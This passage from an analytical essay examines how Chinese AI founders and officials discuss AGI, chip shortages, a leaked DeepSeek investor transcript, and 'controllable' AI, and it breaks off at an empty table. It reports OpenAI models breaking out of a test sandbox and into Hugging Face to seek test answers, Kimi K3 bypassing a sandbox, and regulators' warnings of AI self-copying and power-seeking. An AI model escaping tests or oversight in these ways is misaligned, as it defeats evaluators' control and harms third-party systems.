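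Speakers at AGI-Next, held at one of China's leading universities, also had something to gain from describing a shortage. Tang said the government might help by giving researchers more time for real innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more money and computing power for "China's AGI industry". Although officials dislike the race framing, Li had asked the panellists a question that assumed companies from two countries were competing for first place, and they answered it on those terms.

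Two months earlier, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had taken a very different view of chips. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reported that he predicted too much computing power, not too little. He was speaking on the company's campus to the coaches and winners of an international student programming contest, and Huawei recorded their visit in *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025).

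Chip sellers don't usually predict a glut. But Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and Huawei cannot make enough of them, so Ren had reason to play down the shortage. Lin had reason to emphasize it because he needed more chips than he could get. Their places in the supply chain explain their different statements better than the self-reliance policy does, since it applied to both men.

### How a private meeting became public

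DeepSeek did not attend AGI-Next. Liang had largely avoided public speaking since 2024, so there was little to compare with the other founders' remarks until July 2026, when a 42-page PDF began to circulate on Chinese social media. According to its heading, it was the record of an online meeting on 20 May with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

The document has obvious weaknesses as evidence. According to its introductory note, which Yao Yun (2026) quotes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, software transcribed a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes, and AI then tidied the text without separating the speakers. The note warned of errors in names and numbers and told readers to check the original audio. Yao searched for the audio inside and outside China and could not find it.

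People also edited the text as it spread. A full Chinese version on the financial site Gelonghui labels the speakers, although according to the original note, nobody had separated them. It also uses asterisks in place of the name of another developer, whose openness Liang describes as forced.

Some of the errors change the meaning. An investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the level of "Office". The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian business that translated part of the meeting, says "MILES" is DeepSeek's own training software. The words more likely refer to Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's Claude models, since the investor is asking about targets that a coding agent might reach. On that reading, Liang was telling investors he was fairly confident that DeepSeek could match Opus, but not Mythos. The newsletter's reading makes this frank statement about American competition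 seem to be about office software.

Other evidence supports the document. According to Yao Yun, the newspaper National Business Daily reported on 23 July that an institution involved in the investment had confirmed the meeting and its content. Other journalists had described parts of it before the leak. Jiang (2026) reported on 18 June, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was still pursuing AGI.

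That earlier reporting supports the passages on AGI and open models much better than those on chips. The only public sources for the chip numbers, and for where DeepSeek gets its chips, are the transcript and one unnamed investor's general assurance. DeepSeek has not authenticated any of the transcript. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as officially unconfirmed.

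### What the transcript contains

#### A route to AGI

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's goal is AGI and that its products are by-products. In his account, models first learned language, then learned to reason step by step, and in 2026 were learning to act as agents. The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as a new employee does in the first two months of a job. He says that nobody has yet found a method that works.

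A model that could keep learning would be able to develop its own successor. Liang notes that this point is popularly called the "singularity", but he expects a gradual process. He puts robots last because he would like AI to do most of the design work. He already wants each DeepSeek model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own staff, since that speeds up work on the next one.

This is a research plan for recursive self-improvement, more specific than Eddie Wu's public account of Alibaba's path to superintelligence. Liang gives no date for AGI. He expects Chinese developers to catch up with foreign ones on the current type of AI within a year or two, but says this would not be AGI.

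#### Nvidia chips, Huawei chips and "noncompliant" ones

Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. More chips were on the way, "basically all Nvidia". He said he would buy as many as he could at a reasonable price and would pay something extra to get them. He would be delighted to spend all the new funding on chips within six months, but he doubted that enough were for sale.

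Liang is also buying from Huawei, which had set aside about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek. He estimates that four of them do the work of one Nvidia chip, so the allocation equals about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Large internet companies were getting perhaps ten times as many Huawei chips. Liang says they need Huawei's chips more than he does, because DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips (不合规的卡). He does not explain which rules those chips break, but if the software transcribed him correctly, he probably meant American export rules.

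Liang says he buys from Huawei to help it build up the software around its chips. Developers have long depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have found Chinese chips hard to use without an equivalent. He says DeepSeek has trained a model on Nvidia chips while hardly using Nvidia's software, using a programming language called TileLang instead, and can do the same on Huawei's chips. He predicts that within a year everyone will see that the software problem is solved. He expects Huawei's limited production to remain a problem for about three years, and would be surprised if it lasted five.

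He gives Washington much of the credit for this, and by his account its export controls pushed developers towards self-reliance more than Beijing's urging did. If DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's chips freely, he says, it would be hard for Chinese chips to replace them, but because it can't, everyone has to make the Chinese ones work.

#### The gap, and a "historic mission"

Liang attributes the whole difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power. He says talent is not an obstacle, because Chinese researchers work in both countries and those who stayed in China are about as able as those who left. He estimates that the largest American model has 800 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step), compared with tens of billions for Chinese models.

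Training a model of that size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting preliminary experiments. Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek would cover 8% of that requirement. Liang says the shortage has basically no solution for now, so DeepSeek will perfect smaller models and wait. American companies seldom publish such figures, and the 800 billion is Liang's guess.

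Within a few sentences, he estimates that China is 12 months behind, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally "two years". He settles on the slogan that China is one to two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power. He would like to cut the lag to six or even three months. Given the large gap in resources, he considers it unrealistic for China to overtake the United States across the board, though it might do so in a few chosen areas.

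Liang's phrase "historic mission" (历史性的使命) attracted the most comment. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes it as a sign that he has somewhat settled into the role of national champion. In the Chinese text, the mission is narrower than that suggests. Liang says that reversing the belief that Chinese chips lack good software is perhaps a historic mission. He explains the goal of AGI by goodwill towards the world and a wish to make something useful to people, and does not describe it as a mission for China.

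Liang used national language when he talked about chips, where official policy is most insistent, but not when he talked about AGI. He seems to share the aim of self-reliance, but even on chips he did not borrow the official wording. The phrase "independent and controllable" does not appear anywhere in the Chinese text. The nearest thing to a Party slogan is "seek truth from facts", which Chinese managers also use as an ordinary idiom.

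Liang also told investors that the government would not give him a cent. A month later the round closed at more than 50 billion yuan, including 1 billion from the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. Liang was explaining why DeepSeek must eventually earn money, so he probably meant that the state would not rescue the company, not that it could not invest.

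### Compared with his public record

Liang has said little in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a reprinted news profile from January 2025, found two media interviews, both with the Chinese outlet Waves. Yu Lili (2023) wrote up the first in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the second, from July 2024.

| Subject | Interviews in 2023 and 2024 | Investor meeting in 2026 (unconfirmed) |
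|---|---|---|
| AGI | The company's aim from its founding, pursued out of curiosity | Still the aim, with a route through continual learning and models that develop their successors |
| Chip shortage | The ban on advanced chips is a bigger problem than money | No solution for now, with detailed figures |
| Suppliers | A stock built up over years to 10,000 chips | New purchases mostly from Nvidia, some from Huawei, some "noncompliant" |
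| Gap with the United States | A year or two, but the real gap is between originality and imitation | A year or two, and all of it due to computing power |
| China's part | Contribute new technology instead of only applying other people's | Make AI cheaper than anyone else, and prove that Chinese chips are usable |

Liang's public and private statements about AGI match. He named it as his goal before DeepSeek was famous, before it took state money and before the AI+ plan existed. He repeated that goal to investors in private and told them that focusing on products would be premature for as long as he could foresee. If he had been using AGI as a slogan for the public, he might have told investors something more modest about profits.

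He had also been frank about chips in public, telling Waves in 2024 that American restrictions worried him more than fundraising did. So the view that sounds so stark in the transcript was already in print, and Tang and Lin had said similar things at AGI-Next.

His explanation of the gap did change, from a habit of imitation in 2024 to a lack of chips in 2026. By then DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese lab could be original, which may have changed his mind. He was also asking outside investors for about 30 billion yuan to spend largely on chips, which gave him a reason to call chips the main problem.

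The interviews contain nothing like the transcript's detail about suppliers. That detail is the most awkward part of the transcript for a company that many Chinese people see as proof that the country can succeed under sanctions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A founder who then filled his data centres with Nvidia's products would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

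### After the leak

Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, found that the transcript had gone viral on mainland social media, where readers admired Liang's talk of "restraint", his word for low prices and open models. Many treated it as a lesson in management.

Within days, on 25 July, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company had told some prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round for now. DeepSeek had wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of 480 billion. Unnamed sources told Fan and Li that the pause was partly due to Liang's frustration over online reports of his remarks, and that the deal might resume. Bloomberg, the reporters' employer, had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to its questions.

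Other outlets overstated how certain the story was. Pearl (2026), in *DeepSeek’s Normally Boring CEO Is Reportedly Spiraling After Supposed Leak*, inferred from the same report that DeepSeek had probably cancelled the round. On 26 July an unnamed person at DeepSeek told a Chinese reporter that the reported link between the leak and the fundraising was not credible and that most outside information was false or guesswork. Sina Finance's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资* (2026) included the denial and noted that the company had made no official response. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. Bloomberg's were close to the deal, while the denial is too general to show which part of the story was wrong.

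Copies of the transcript also reportedly disappeared from Tencent's WeChat. Pearl adds that a version apparently posted by a Tencent-owned publication had become a dead link. But the link points to a newsletter called Hello China Tech, so the dead link is poor evidence of what Tencent did.

A removal does not show who ordered it. Officials could have asked for it, but so could DeepSeek, because the meeting was confidential. The person who posted a copy could have reconsidered and deleted it. Tencent had put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek about a month earlier and might have acted unasked to spare its partner embarrassment.

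The copies and coverage that survived are better evidence of whether officials intervened. An account on NetEase, another Chinese platform whose owner had invested in DeepSeek, published a lightly edited transcript on 23 July. Sina ran Yao Yun's article about it the same day, and Gelonghui hosted the whole text, including the passage on "noncompliant" chips. Beijing is usually more thorough when it wants a document removed from the Chinese internet. If officials did intervene, they did so in a limited way or too late.

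Some publishers were cautious, with no sign that anyone had ordered them to be. The Low Down called parts of the transcript sensitive and printed only selected answers. It left out the answer about Huawei's allocation and "noncompliant" chips but kept everything Liang said in the question session about AI that speeds up its own development.

### What one private record can show about self-censorship

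Two remarks in the transcript are direct signs that Liang and his colleagues separated what they could say in public from what they could not. When Liang gave the figure of 16,000 Huawei chips, he said it could probably be made public. Earlier, the host had told investors that Liang had shared sensitive information, and asked them not to record the screen or pass on figures such as the number of chips. Neither man asked anyone to keep quiet about AGI, self-improving models or being behind the United States.

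The figure Liang thought he could release was also the one that fits government policy, since it shows DeepSeek buying Chinese chips. The host's request covered the total, which consisted mostly of Nvidia's products. One would expect this from a founder adapting to the goal of self-reliance, but also from one with no interest in Beijing's opinion, since rivals could use the total to work out what DeepSeek can train and sellers could use it to raise their prices. Admitting to "noncompliant" chips could also lead Washington to investigate, which may have worried him more than a reprimand at home. The transcript doesn't include a reason for the secrecy.

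Liang hardly speaks in public, so there is no public occasion in 2026 on which he faced the same questions and gave safer answers. Without one, we can't show that he censors himself. His silence could itself be self-censorship, but he was already known for it when DeepSeek was an obscure branch of a hedge fund. Wu's two speeches in autumn 2025 allow a better comparison between audiences, although neither was private.

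The investor meeting was also less private than it seems. Liang wanted his listeners' money, and optimism about AGI helps to justify a valuation of tens of billions of dollars. A state fund eventually invested, and if its staff were listening in May, his audience included officials or people who report to them. The published versions do not identify the investors who asked questions.

Liang is also not representative of other founders. He put 20 billion yuan of his own into the round and kept control of the company, so he could tell investors that revenue was a secondary concern. The head of a listed company who said the same would be in trouble with shareholders even before officials reacted. Founders who saw these remarks leak will probably be more careful in closed meetings too, which would make the next such record less candid.

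## How does "safe and controllable" affect what leaders say about risk?

Chinese company leaders speak more boldly about AGI than their government, but most have been more guarded than officials about the risk of disaster. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed an article warning that AI could threaten human survival. The clearest warnings from company staff over the previous year were about jobs and human oversight. The official phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" makes it easy to endorse safety without describing what might go wrong.

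### Four meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese word for "controllable", 可控, does not specify who should control what. In DigiChina's forum on WAIC 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, pointed out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Officials also use it to mean human control of the AI system itself, which is what foreign safety researchers usually have in mind.

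| Meaning | Who should be in control | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | The Party and its regulators | A chatbot gives the public banned information |
| Cybersecurity | The operator of the system | An attacker poisons an AI agent's data or takes it over |
| Domestic supply (自主可控) | Chinese companies | A foreign government cuts off chips or software |
| Human command | The people who build and use the AI | An agent ignores its limits and nobody can stop it |

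China's binding rules deal mainly with political control and data protection. According to The Star, they make Zhipu a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts them with a Californian law that requires companies to plan for an AI system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A model that never discussed a banned subject would be controllable in this political sense even if its developer could not stop it from copying itself to another computer.

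A writer can also demand controllable AI while dismissing the fear of losing control of it. Yang Jianlei did so in June 2026 in his contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of *Qiushi*. He asks for "independent and controllable" computing and admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. But he calls the panic about machines replacing people a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He sees AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own.

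Regulators' May 2026 guidelines for AI agents address both cybersecurity and human control. They list data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover, while users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. The guidelines therefore cover agents that go wrong on their own as well as those hijacked by criminals.

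The meanings of "controllable" can also conflict. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, other Chinese companies can run it without a foreign supplier's permission, which makes the supply more controllable. But anyone can then modify and redistribute the model with little oversight, which makes its behaviour harder to control. A founder who calls an open model "controllable" may therefore be right only about its supply.

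### Safety without a disaster

Xi told WAIC on 17 July 2026 that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and compared it to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the line, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It warned about biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people in one point of view, the abuse of personal data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Xi's speech also mentioned loss of control, but the commentary does not discuss AI escaping human control. An executive who borrowed its language would sound loyal and responsible without alarming anyone.

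A promise to "ensure" that AI is controllable only makes sense if people know how to control it. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rejected that assumption in April 2026 on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. He said that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. His point is hard to express in the official vocabulary, which describes the result officials want but leaves out the possibility that nobody can achieve it.

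In the 2024 safety pledge, company leaders adopt this vocabulary in writing, presenting safety as a means to growth. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated. A Chinese developer could go further than officials ask by inviting such monitors in.

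A company leader can emphasize domestic supply while showing little concern about runaway AI. In a 2026 interview, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek defined "independent and controllable" as beginning with training on Chinese chips. According to the interview's headline, there is no need to worry about models getting out of control for now because more urgent problems are at hand. An editor may have written the headline, but it attributes to Liu much less concern about loss of control than regulators had expressed in their publications since 2024.

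### How official warnings became more explicit

#### Diplomats and regulators before Xi

Chinese diplomats were talking about AI escaping human control three years before Xi's WAIC speech. Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng also briefed the Council that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. MIRI collected remarks that suggest China would cooperate, so its selection shows what Chinese speakers have been willing to say but not how often they say it.

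Regulators then set out how control might be lost. According to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with people for control. The revised framework of September 2025 added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

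An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, so *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was not the first official outlet to carry a warning about survival. A commentary on technical guidance reaches fewer people than *Qiushi*, but company staff who deal with safety rules would have had reason to read it.

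#### Xi in January and July 2026

In late January 2026, Xi told a study session for Party leaders that China was on the cusp of an epoch-making technological revolution. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that China must not let new technology "spiral out of control". The Star's article treats this as a warning about AI. Arcesati thinks he meant future technologies in general, and considers the July speech Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. If she is right, the January remarks show that Xi was worried about disruptive technology, but they are weak evidence that he had rogue AI in mind.

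Xi's July speech was much less ambiguous. In the official English text, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly or leave it until the end of their remarks. In this speech, it was the second of Xi's four main points.

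Lu attributes the change partly to Chinese models coming close to the frontier, so that their dangers no longer seemed remote. She also says Beijing wanted to lead global AI governance, which requires engaging with fears that other countries share. Her second reason would explain why Xi chose an international conference for his most explicit warning, but the first is more relevant to companies because it could lead to new rules. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on which models companies may publish. The prospect of such rules gives founders a reason to avoid dramatic warnings about their own models, which would strengthen the case for restricting them.

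#### "Inherent and secondary" risks

Xi also asked officials to pay close attention to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks usually means those that arise within the technology, and secondary risks those that come from its use and effects, but Xi did not define either term in the passage that Party media now quote. Arcesati saw the distinction as one clue that he might be worried about safety flaws in the design of models. She was not sure, and added that an essay published the day before in the Party's top theory journal took "human control" to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

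Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, gave a less alarming explanation in the *People's Daily* on 1 December. He listed false output, data abuse and deepfakes as "inherent and application" risks, and systems that get out of control as a cause of "secondary" risks to public safety and ethics. Arcesati reads "inherent" as a hint that Xi feared a rogue AI, but Zhang does not put loss of control in that category. He recommends audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and wants companies to build safety assessments into research and operations.

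Zhang has no authority to say what Xi meant, but his article shows that the phrase can be read in widely different ways. A company leader who repeats it could be thinking of superintelligence or only of chatbots that invent facts, and listeners could not tell which.

#### An American accident

Real events gave Party media a reason to be more specific. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, looking for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website a week after Xi's speech, compared the models to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

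The article, signed Zhong Yan, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and balances it with the scepticism of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong says more and more people see the danger as real rather than science fiction. He criticises American policy for following the market and neglecting safety. He asks the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and add guardrails, but says refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer.

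The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. That made it harder to blame American policy, but the *Qiushi* article still gave Chinese executives a convenient way to discuss loss of control as something that happens to American companies.

In an essay of 13 September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen does not mention human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that harvest personal data. Beijing was managing these problems of political control and cybersecurity long before anyone there wrote about an intelligence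 explosion.

### What *Qiushi* printed in November

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article on the global governance of AI. The byline, Qing Yuan, gives no position or institution, which suggests a pen name. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after mentions of faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

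Qing Yuan makes three claims in this passage, each less certain than the last: frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints; during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect; and there might even be major safety risks that threaten human survival. The article never uses 失控, the official term for loss of control.

According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. It could then mean only that AI is improving quickly. But earlier in the article, Qing Yuan describes advanced agents as already showing signs of continual "self-evolution", which makes the stronger meaning more likely.

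The recommendations are much milder than the warning and don't include slowing down. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's formula about keeping AI under human control and calls for safety red lines without saying what would cross them. Qing Yuan also says that governments should leave companies reasonable room to experiment and help the real economy benefit from AI, and that countries should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief.

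#### How much authority it has

Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie history of China's AI policy, calls the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The LessWrong post that reports his view adds that some may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Both could be right. *Qiushi* usually explains decisions the leadership has already made, but no published decision or speech by Xi is known to mention a threat to human survival.

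The phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is more likely than the survival warning to be an official formulation. Xi used it in July, *Qiushi*'s writers repeated it word for word in July and November, and Zhang quoted it in the *People's Daily* in December. The survival warning has spread less. *Qiushi*'s website printed it again on 27 November, but in an extract from the same article, which shows only that the editors were comfortable with it. Zhang did not mention survival in his piece, which he wrote two weeks after the warning first appeared.

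Party journals had also printed the opposite view. *Red Flag Manuscripts* had published Yang's article dismissing fears about machines five months earlier, though its editors presented it as one of three scholars' opinions for readers' reference. If the leadership had concluded that an intelligence explosion was a danger, officials would probably have started repeating the point, but by early December there was little sign of that.

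The timing suggests that the article may also have been meant partly for foreign readers, to show that China took global governance seriously. *Qiushi* published it three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to do "joint guardrails" for AI. Whatever its purpose, the article meant that after 16 November a founder who talked about threats to human survival could cite the Party's own journal.

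### Who may ask for a slowdown

Ten months before that, on 9 January 2026, the state-employed scientist Zeng Yi had used an interview in the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, to call for slower development. The interview, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), was a conversation with the paper's commentator Peng Fei. It appeared before Xi's warning at the January study session, but foreign readers mostly know it from the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published on 12 February.

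Zeng distinguishes AGI from superintelligence more sharply than most Chinese executives do. He regards AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and could develop its own consciousness, so people might not be able to understand or control it. Even a small difference between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe, because it would pursue those goals so effectively.

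Zeng also thinks the usual way of making models safe, training them to produce answers that people rate highly, will probably fail for superintelligence. He would like AI to develop its own moral intuition and empathy instead of obeying values that people impose on it. Until the foundations for safety are solid, he says, it would be "better to slow down a bit" than to chase quick results and put humanity in danger it cannot escape.

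The Chinese and English versions differ on who should act. In the *People's Daily* text, Peng complains that some developed countries have "the accelerator to the floor" on superintelligence. Zeng then says that all states have a duty to prevent reckless development, especially developed countries with advanced technology. The English version drops "developed" and refers to countries with advanced AI technologies. Beijing counts China as a developing country, so Chinese readers could read Zeng's remark as aimed mainly at the United States, while the English wording includes China. The interview did not commit the *People's Daily* to Zeng's opinion, and *China Daily* printed a disclaimer.

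#### The foreign ministry's reply

In September 2026, three researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk. China's state-run Global Times first reported the researchers' fears fairly plainly, in an article that Cowhig (2026) translated, but within days it attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic.

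Reuters asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, for China's position in mid-September. His answer was shorter than his comments on other subjects. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, he said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition only hinder sensible governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. He also supported open and inclusive development. iXBT concluded that Beijing sees no reason for a pause. This is a fair guess at the policy, but in the remarks it quotes, Guo criticises how Americans were conducting the argument and does not mention a pause.

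Guo's reply and Zeng's interview conflict less than they seem to. Zeng was speaking as a scientist about superintelligence, after an open letter had called for a temporary ban on developing it and eight months before Amodei's proposal. Guo was speaking for the state, after executives from the leading American companies had suggested a slowdown that would also bind their Chinese rivals. A Chinese founder who backed a slowdown in January could have cited Zeng and the *People's Daily*, but by September the same position would have meant siding with Amodei against the foreign ministry.

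By October, Party outlets had printed much of the debate about whether AI is dangerous, as Zeng's interview and the *Qiushi* articles show. Researchers at Fudan University even put "the age of superintelligence" in the title of a report on its risks for a WAIC forum in July, and their advisers included a specialist from the state electronics standards institute. The writer Fang Shimin (2026) therefore overstated his case when he claimed in October, in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑*, that such a debate could not take place in China and that the authorities would not allow one. He thought too many people there were excited about making money and overtaking the United States, and his description fits company leaders better than scientists.

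### What company leaders said

The timeline puts officials, scientists and companies side by side.

| Date | Officials and Party media | Scientists | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun: people need a stop button | Zeng Yi: AI could cause extinction | |
| 2024 | Framework: AI might compete with people for control | | Seventeen companies promise "high-level safety" |
| June 2025 | | Andrew Yao: models will deceive people, and the risks are "existential" | |
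| September 2025 | Revised framework: a sudden "leap" in intelligence | | |
| November 2025 | | | Chen Deli, DeepSeek: AI could take over all work |
| January 2026 | Xi: do not let technology spiral out of control | Zeng Yi: better to slow down a bit | |
| July 2026 | Xi: forestall loss of control of AI | Fudan report on superintelligence | |
| September 2026 | Foreign ministry criticises "fearmongering" | | |
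| 2 November 2026 | | | Tang Jie, Zhipu: self-improvement creates risks for oversight |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi*: a possible threat to human survival | | |

Scientists were the first to speak about extinction, and regulators described loss of control before the company leaders in the table said anything comparable. The groups of scientists and officials overlap, since Zeng and Yao both help lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Zeng works for a state academy.

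#### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave the bleakest public forecast by anyone at a leading Chinese AI company. He spoke at the World Internet Conference on 7 November 2025, the same day Eddie Wu spoke there about superintelligence. The moderator asked about DeepSeek's success and its open-source approach, but Chen chose to talk about harm (Reuters, *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity*, 2025).

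Chen said he was extremely positive about AI as a technology but negative about what it could do to society. He expected it to help people in the short term. Within five to ten years it would be good enough to threaten some jobs, and within ten to twenty it could take over the rest of the work people do. Society would then face "a massive challenge", and technology companies would have to act as its "defender".

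The official vocabulary doesn't cover this fear well. An AI that did everyone's job exactly as its owners wished would be safe, reliable and controllable in all four senses, and Chen's disaster would still happen. Chen also went further than the government, which worries about employment but has not forecast the end of human work. The State Council released its document on AI and jobs almost a year after he spoke.

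Chen did not talk about machines escaping control or killing people, though foreign headlines about a "dark" future for humanity could suggest that he did. He had less at stake than a chief executive, since he spoke as a researcher and DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to reassure. But this was the company's first public appearance in months, at a government-organised conference, so the choice of subject was probably deliberate. Wu, whose company is listed, told the same conference that superintelligence was far in the future.

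#### Tang Jie on self-improvement

Tang Jie's warning is closer to the official idea of losing control. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that in early November 2026 Tang, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own development, as a critical route to AGI. Tang argued that it could transform research but would create new risks for human oversight.

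Tang spoke two weeks before *Qiushi* warned about an intelligence explosion, so he was not echoing that article. He was also not the first to make the connection, since the regulators' 2025 framework had already described a sudden leap in intelligence followed by AI seeking power. His remarks matter because Zhipu is building what he warned about. The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and self-improvement had become a goal for several Chinese developers during the year. Tang treated the loss of oversight as a problem to solve on the way to AGI, not a reason to stop.

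Other leaders who discuss the same technology say less about its dangers. Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the leaked record of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng described models that develop their own successors but did not mention the risks.

### Where leaders stop short

Since 2024, American lab leaders have published long essays on where AI is going and what could go wrong. Michael Parekh's newsletter *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026) compared fourteen such voices with the Chinese record and found that China was not producing the same essays. This is a demanding standard, because Chinese founders publish few long essays on any subject, and Liang hardly speaks in public. But Wu had a whole speech to describe superintelligence and Tang had a summit to discuss AGI, so a lack of opportunity does not explain the difference.

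The LessWrong post suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. People who expect a very capable tool will worry about jobs, as Chen did, while people who expect something far beyond human ability have more reason to worry about survival. This fits most of the statements above except Wu's, since he expected superintelligence and dwelt on its benefits.

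Official wording is a weak explanation for company leaders' silence after July 2026. Before Xi spoke, a founder might have wondered whether talk of losing control would sound disloyal. Afterwards he could quote Xi, and Tang's remarks show that a co-founder of a listed company felt able to raise the subject. If fear of using the wrong phrase had been the main obstacle, more leaders should have followed, although four months is a short time to judge.

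None of the company leaders quoted here has backed a pause, predicted human extinction or said that present safety methods will fail against superintelligence. Zeng, who does not sell AI models, has said all three in some form. Using the official phrase "safe and controllable" commits a founder to much less. He can promise control over his products without admitting that he may not know how to keep it.

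## Is policy the cause, or would company leaders speak this way anyway?

If Beijing's policy shapes what company leaders say, their wording should change soon after an important new policy document. The same leader should also sound more official at a state event than at a company one, and leaders whose companies depend more on the state should stay closer to its language. Leaders' use of stock phrases such as "AI+" fits these predictions fairly well, but their talk about AGI mostly doesn't.

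### Does AGI talk change after a new document?

The table sets five policy events beside what company leaders said before and after each one.

| Policy event | Before | After | Change in AGI talk | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
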